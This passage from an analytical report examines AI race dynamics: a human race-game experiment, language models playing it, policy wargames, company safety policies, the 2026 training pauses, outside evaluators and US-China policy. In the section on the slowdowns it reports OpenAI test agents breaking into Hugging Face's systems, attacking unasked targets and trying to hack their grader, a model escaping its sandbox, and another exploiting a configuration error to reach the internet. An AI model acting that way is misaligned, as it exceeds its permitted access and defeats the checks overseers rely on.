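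The higher figure at 10 per cent is difficult to interpret. Domingos and Han added that version after seeing the first results and recruited for it separately. About 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allows for similarities between players in the same pair.

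The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were then about 2.4 times as high, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 3.0. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 per cent of the time. However, Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and its size depends on the method. For players who had themselves just chosen Safe, one analysis gives a ratio of 1.9. Another, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, finds a ratio of 1.3, which could just about be due to chance. The lower figure may be too low, since a pair's general level comes partly from the two players copying each other.

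Copying can also protect safety, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Players in the experiment saw each other's moves after every round, and when one played Safe, it made the other more likely to play Safe in reply.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The 95 per cent interval runs from almost no reduction to 44 per cent, and the result is not significant when players' first moves are left out of the analysis. After both had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with the player in front somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The claim is hard to test partly because a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders included many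 people who were inclined to take risks anyway.

Every participant had a rival, and no comparison group did the same task alone. The experiment therefore shows how people behaved in a race, but not whether competition made them less careful.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game. Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study extends their work rather than independently checking it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these are small, cheap models rather than their makers' best. In the basic version, each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

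| Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | People (from the second round) | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Over the first five rounds, across all risk levels, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time. Opus 5 switched abruptly as the risk rose, choosing Unsafe in practically every round at the lowest risk and in practically none at the highest. By the payoffs above, those choices leave a pair best off. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, which could be expected to make the same choice, so the result does not show what it would do against a rival that cheated.

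GPT-5.4-nano's average is very close to the human average, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues measured which facts about a race best predicted the next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied far more among themselves. An algorithm that sorted the opening rounds of all the races by similarity found eleven common patterns of play. The human players as a group used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

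Pham and colleagues also added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, at six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, with an increase of 82 points for Claude Opus 5. If a government or company asks an AI system how fast to move in a real race, the wording of the request could largely determine the answer. Officials who describe their own organisation as bold might get a recommendation to rush and mistake it for independent advice.

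It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. In another test, the letters P and Q replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". Changing the story around the game affected Qwen's choices when P stood for Safe but not when Q did, although the rules were identical. A stronger model may well do better, but a model used as an adviser can recite the rules of a race and give a fluent recommendation without having followed what has happened in it.

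Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily, as it would be expected to if each new rival made the race more dangerous. But this is weak evidence against the formal models, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. When every company chooses Safe, each earns 1 point per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 points per round in a race of five.

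The narrow range of the models' play also matters for military planning. Wolfe (2026) observes in *Playing the Adversary* that military interest in AI has centred on its use as an aid to decisions. Wolfe instead examines an AI system that plays the opposing state in a war game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. If such a system behaves as uniformly as the models in the race game, planners could learn to beat one kind of opponent and be unprepared for a human government that behaves differently.

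### Role-playing a race

In role-play exercises, people with relevant experience can argue, bargain and propose their own courses of action, which the online players could not do. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which participants explore how advanced AI might develop. Its three lead facilitators answered an independent party's structured questions about what they had learned from games played between September 2020 and July 2024. One lesson they thought policymakers needed to hear was that AI poses many kinds of risk to society, starting with immediate ones such as disinformation.

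These are the considered impressions of people who watched many games, not measurements. A strategy game's rules reflect its designers' view of how AI works. If the rules make a rushed system likely to fail, players who rush will see disasters, and the number of disasters will be weak evidence of the real risk. Such a game is more useful for finding moves and misunderstandings that its designers had not thought of.

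The exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* dealt with a race more directly. In six runs, participants played senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then learned that an American company asking for support claimed to have already reached AGI.

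Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Girven, a member of the RAND team, writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with technical and geopolitical uncertainty at the same time.

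This fits the formal models, in which the value of being first strongly affects how much risk players accept. It is weak evidence about cause, because participants brought their beliefs with them. People who already distrusted China may have been readier both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour a hard line. The scenario also specified that China was racing, so participants could not find out whether an American offer of restraint would have changed its plans. A stronger test would give some groups intelligence that the advantage will last and others that it will fade, and would have a second team play China.

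Most other recent exercises are about emergencies, not racing. In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* scenario, participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Exercises like these can reveal gaps in a government's preparations, but they do not test whether competition makes an emergency more likely.

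### Small stakes and private losses

A winner who suffered a setback in the online race lost a little over £2. Such low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may gamble more freely with £2 than a company would with its survival. But the players had no investors to satisfy or staff to pay, and those pressures might make a real company that is falling behind more desperate than any player.

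The players, whose average age was about 28, also decided alone and within two minutes. At a company, managers, safety staff and lawyers take part in the decision to release a model, and they may restrain one another or all defer to the same impatient executive. The officials in role-play exercises are closer to the people who would decide in a real race, but they face no consequences if they choose badly.

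Risk in the experiment was private, which is the biggest difference from the feared AI disaster. A player who finished behind kept their earnings even if the winner suffered a setback, whereas a global catastrophe caused by an AI system would affect everyone, including those who had lost the race.

Suppose instead that any setback wiped out both players' earnings. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent and a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who always chooses Safe could expect 2.2 points. A player who always chooses Unsafe could expect 10.9, even though either of two independent draws could now wipe out both players' earnings. Players would still have a reason to match a reckless rival, though a weaker one than in the original game, where the figures are 5.4 and 27.2. People might still choose Safe because they did not want to ruin someone else, or because they hoped the rival would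 follow. Domingos and Han's data cannot show whether they would, because no player in their experiment could harm another by failing.

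## What AI companies have done under competition

Companies rarely admit to cutting precautions because of a rival, but two of the leading American developers have added provisions about rivals to their safety policies. One of them cited competition as a reason for dropping its best-known promise.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI uses a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The rules define two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company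 may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared.

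The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival's unguarded model already helps people carry out cyberattacks, a second one adds little to the overall risk, because attackers can use the first. A company could remove a safeguard for this reason, and the next company could then use the same reasoning. Having to announce any change makes this harder to do quietly. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure and wanted room to respond, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard.

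Anthropic's change went further. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains a pledge to pause development and deployment. The original policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each required, and Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. It was the first safety framework of this kind from any company, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

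Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. It said it dropped the pledge because of competition. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

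This is the clearest documentary evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment. However, earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to revise the promise if other developers did not make similar commitments. Anthropic also did not abandon the rest of the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors" remains in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

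Anthropic's argument resembles the reasoning of the players in Tan's model, who assume that a rival will deploy regardless of what they do, and it is only as good as that assumption. In Gan's model, a unilateral pause lowers the risk, though by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic could also be wrong about its own motives or describing them too favorably, since a company that finds a promise inconvenient has good reason to blame its competitors.

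There is less evidence about testing time. In its coverage of the April 2025 changes, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI says it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests that can keep up, while experts still do deeper studies. Automated tests may do the same work much faster than people, so a shorter review is not necessarily worse. But they mostly find the problems they were designed to find, and a short review gives experts less time to notice others.

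### The slowdowns of 2026

Competition does not always keep AI companies from slowing down. OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in 2026 while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic delayed its next model.

OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) traced the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox,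 the closed environment where developers test a model.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by stopping and did not know at the time whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The pause fits the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model in which the danger is high enough for a leader to slow down whatever its rival does. It fits less well with a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would not pause.

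Commercial motives could also explain why OpenAI stopped for a specific fault and started again after fixing it. Business customers will hesitate to buy an agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks other companies, and the developer could face lawsuits, so fixing such a fault is part of finishing the product. If so, the pause would be weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that its customers could not see.

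The second pause was also short. OpenAI restarted on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On 23 October the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and was again using its most advanced models internally. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that it had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. If Radar Digital has the right restart date, then for about three weeks after training resumed, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed it was still paused. Delays of this kind can undo restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

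On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He said the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company planned to use the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

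Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while it continued testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. When it trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will try waiting 14 days before using that model to help build a more powerful one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. At the start of December, OpenAI had resumed training its best models under stricter security, while Anthropic was waiting until January and had promised to wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress.

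Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that gap. The loss may be smaller, because Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and a later start to training might not delay the finished model by as much.

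None of the three slowdowns came from an agreement with rivals. Accidents had more influence, including on companies that did not have them. Amodei wants slower progress partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI is playing a growing part in building its successors. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could take over the whole internet. He urges every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

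Some people close to OpenAI think the response has been far too small. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety and security committee. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published, he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to slow down later, when it matters more. He compares the risk of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He speaks only for himself and calls any such number a subjective opinion. Someone who holds that view would be unlikely to consider an 11-day pause to fix a security fault adequate.

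### Accounts that outsiders cannot check

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the company had delayed anything. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

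Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that something was delayed. In the document, filed on 26 October before it sold its shares, the company told investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its models against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the critic at Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It therefore treats the conflict between safety and speed as a real business risk, though lawyers tend to put every conceivable risk into such documents.

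Anthropic's biggest sacrifice is similarly hard to interpret. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Only a company that is ahead can delay that long and stay near the front, so the decision does not show what Anthropic would have done with a rival one month behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

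The larger difficulty is that there is no AI industry without competition to compare with this one. A monopolist might test its models for longer because nobody could overtake it, or less because its customers would have nowhere else to go and no rival would gain from pointing out its faults. The record also probably makes companies look more cautious than they are, because they announce the pauses they take but seldom disclose the precautions they skip.

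Competition could even have caused some of the caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example of his "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. The 11 safety frameworks that followed Anthropic's are consistent with this account. Governments may also have contributed, since California, New York and the European Union now have laws that build on such frameworks.

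Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticizes Anthropic on this point, arguing that it draws other companies into racing for superintelligence as well as for safety. If Anthropic's safety standard is still inadequate, as thezvi believes, rivals that rise to it are moving faster without becoming safe. The same influence could also lower standards, because other companies have less reason to promise a pause when the first company to promise one withdraws it.

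### Letting outsiders in

Amodei's September essay contains a three-step plan for what he calls pacing the frontier, a phrase used as the title of a public letter in July. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like that of its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, coordination would extend to authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers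 employee-level access*.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute a redaction in public as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

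Other evaluators get much less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish what it finds. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information and be able to publish without approval. "Independent evaluators" can therefore range from people who have a desk at the company and work almost as colleagues to people who read one chapter and whose findings the company may keep private.

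Competition made these arrangements harder to negotiate. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Information that would help METR judge how dangerous a model is may also help a rival copy it. A developer without rivals would have less to hide, although it would still want to keep dangerous details from criminals and foreign spies.

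The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in it. But a company might not renew access for an evaluator that writes a harsh report, and an evaluator that hopes for better access has a reason to be polite. SecureBio is in this position, since Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Bank supervisors do not depend on the bank's goodwill in this way, because the law requires their inspections.

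### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The one-page text calls for four layers of protection at each company. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company corrects any problems.

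The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories left open the possibility of its measures later becoming law. The heads of Microsoft and of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The Accord has no common auditor or agreed method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass their audits by quite different standards.

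None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and none requires a company to publish what the auditors find. A company could meet every term while doubling its speed of development, so the Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the day's message as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

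Little of what happened next can easily be attributed to the Accord. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access in October, but Amodei had committed to that access before the signing. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation, arguing that self-regulation is not enough when a single company could endanger the public by ignoring the rules.

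### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. If AI developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, their customers would get worse products than they would have under competition. Those customers could sue for three times their losses, and in the most serious cases executives can go to prison.

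Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price because low bids might lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

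Agreements about the pace of research can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. A court might give weight to the fact that AI developers would be delaying a technology that might harm the public rather than one that protected it, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that difference.

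Antitrust law leaves room for restraint. A company may slow down on its own, even if it expects its rivals to follow, so Anthropic's six-week delay raises no obvious problem. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that would bind them all. They may usually develop common safety standards, although a court could object if the standards were a cover for limiting output or keeping out smaller firms. The meetings planned under the Accord carry the least legal risk when companies discuss how to test models, and the most if they discuss when each will release one. The president's signature would not protect the companies, because officials cannot exempt an agreement from antitrust law merely by approving it. An evaluator who works inside several companies would also need to avoid sharing one company's plans with another.

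According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, a promise the publication dismisses as one the company would never have to keep. Such an offer is a sensible first move in an assurance game, because the company loses nothing if the others refuse. But an antitrust lawyer might see a public promise to hold back if competitors do likewise as an invitation to collude.

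Legislation would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with their rivals. Amodei proposes rules for frontier companies only. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test their models, and regulators could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. He prefers capability thresholds set by a qualified agency to limits on computing power, but he proposes no figures.

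Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and they want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before any model passes a set threshold. OpenAI argues that with common standards, companies that take more precautions would no longer be at a disadvantage. It left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

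It also suggested perplexity as a measure, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI has published the perplexity record of its own models, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore keep its perplexity above an agreed threshold and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI recommends using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but the companies would first have to agree on which ones.

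## What the United States and China have done

No government ordered the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States and China have mostly tried to strengthen their own AI industries, and the United States has also tried to hold back China's. Since 2024 they have also discussed the dangers of AI, but they have agreed to very little.

### Chip export controls

The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips for training AI models. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales of the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia then designed slower versions just within the limits, and a year later the administration tightened the rules to cover those. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the controls to most of the world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and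 China and Russia would have remained barred from buying them. One aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to apply. It argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). The administration also changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and that summer it allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

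In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build up their own chip industry. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A ban on exports to China does not stop these rentals, because the chips never enter the country. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tenders, which found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. They acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.

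Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that China would make its own if the United States sold none. If Bessent is right about the H200, China is building its own chip industry even with American chips on offer, so selling them may do little to prevent that.

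Chip controls are the only government measure in this record that slows AI development, and they slow only China's. A longer lead could give American developers more time for precautions, but American officials have not proposed using it this way. When asked about the race after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent replied "We must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He argued that the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

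### Winning the race and writing the rules

Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the plan mentions China only twice and has no geopolitical perspective. A few weeks before Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, he asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

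China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and urges the country to take the "commanding heights" of science and technology. The American online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) quotes the phrase as evidence of how fierce the competition is.

China has also tried to shape international rules. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration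 rejects this. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Dodge and Hochberg think China favours limits on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. Their argument depends on the cheating, because a limit that both sides kept would tend to preserve the American lead. Their evidence that China would cheat is mainly its record in trade agreements and German and Soviet breaches of arms treaties. They describe the 2025 proposals as calling for international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. Sharing technology would help a country that is catching up but would not slow the leader much, so the proposals are better evidence that China wants access and influence than that it wants a pause.

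### AGI or wide adoption

Americans who argue for developing AGI quickly usually assume that China is racing to build it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics objected that the commission offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese programme.

The best evidence that China is racing for AGI comes from its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Chinese models also stay within several months of the best American ones, which suggests that at least some Chinese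 developers are trying to reach the frontier.

Those who think China mainly wants to put AI to use point to the government's instructions to officials. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan aims for devices and agents that use AI to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. Xi had told the Politburo that April that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Chinese developers also have far less computing power than their American rivals, so useful products are a more realistic aim than a lead in the largest models. Brookings' account of several Chinese AI races, some shaped by shortages, fits this view.

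Both sides can cite some of the same facts. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and run, which makes AI cheap and helps it spread, but Dodge and Hochberg see these releases as a way to damage the business of leading American companies. The five-year plan's line about "commanding heights" also does little to settle the disagreement, because it refers to science and technology in general.

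The evidence partly supports both views. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but their government has focused more on AI adoption. Chinese executives, like American ones, may talk about AGI partly to attract investors and staff. But published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, and Beijing could change its priorities if it came to believe that AGI was close and would be decisive.

Much of the case against slowing down assumes, as Tan's model does, that the rival will deploy AGI anyway. If China is mainly pursuing adoption and the United States races because it assumes otherwise, American officials could turn China into the competitor they fear, because Beijing would have to judge how much a long American lead might harm it. Even if China is only following closely, it limits how long American companies can pause, but a six-month gap allows delays much longer than Anthropic's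 six weeks.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The two countries' first substantive understanding on military AI was very narrow. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The 2024 statement required little of either side, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine decide. It also leaves out most of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. If an AI system mistook a satellite image for a missile launch and a second system recommended a response, a president who accepted the recommendation would have made the decision, but based on the systems' output. War on the Rocks raises this kind of influence as a concern and cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, tended towards nuclear options in simulated crises. It adds that in the spring of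 2026 a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. The 2024 statement would not have prevented such an error.

### The September 2026 summit

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China announced the dialogue first. At that point, Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

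The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. This arrangement gives AI a regular place on the agenda of two senior officials, but neither is an AI specialist, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but their texts differ. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the State Council on the same points:

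| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

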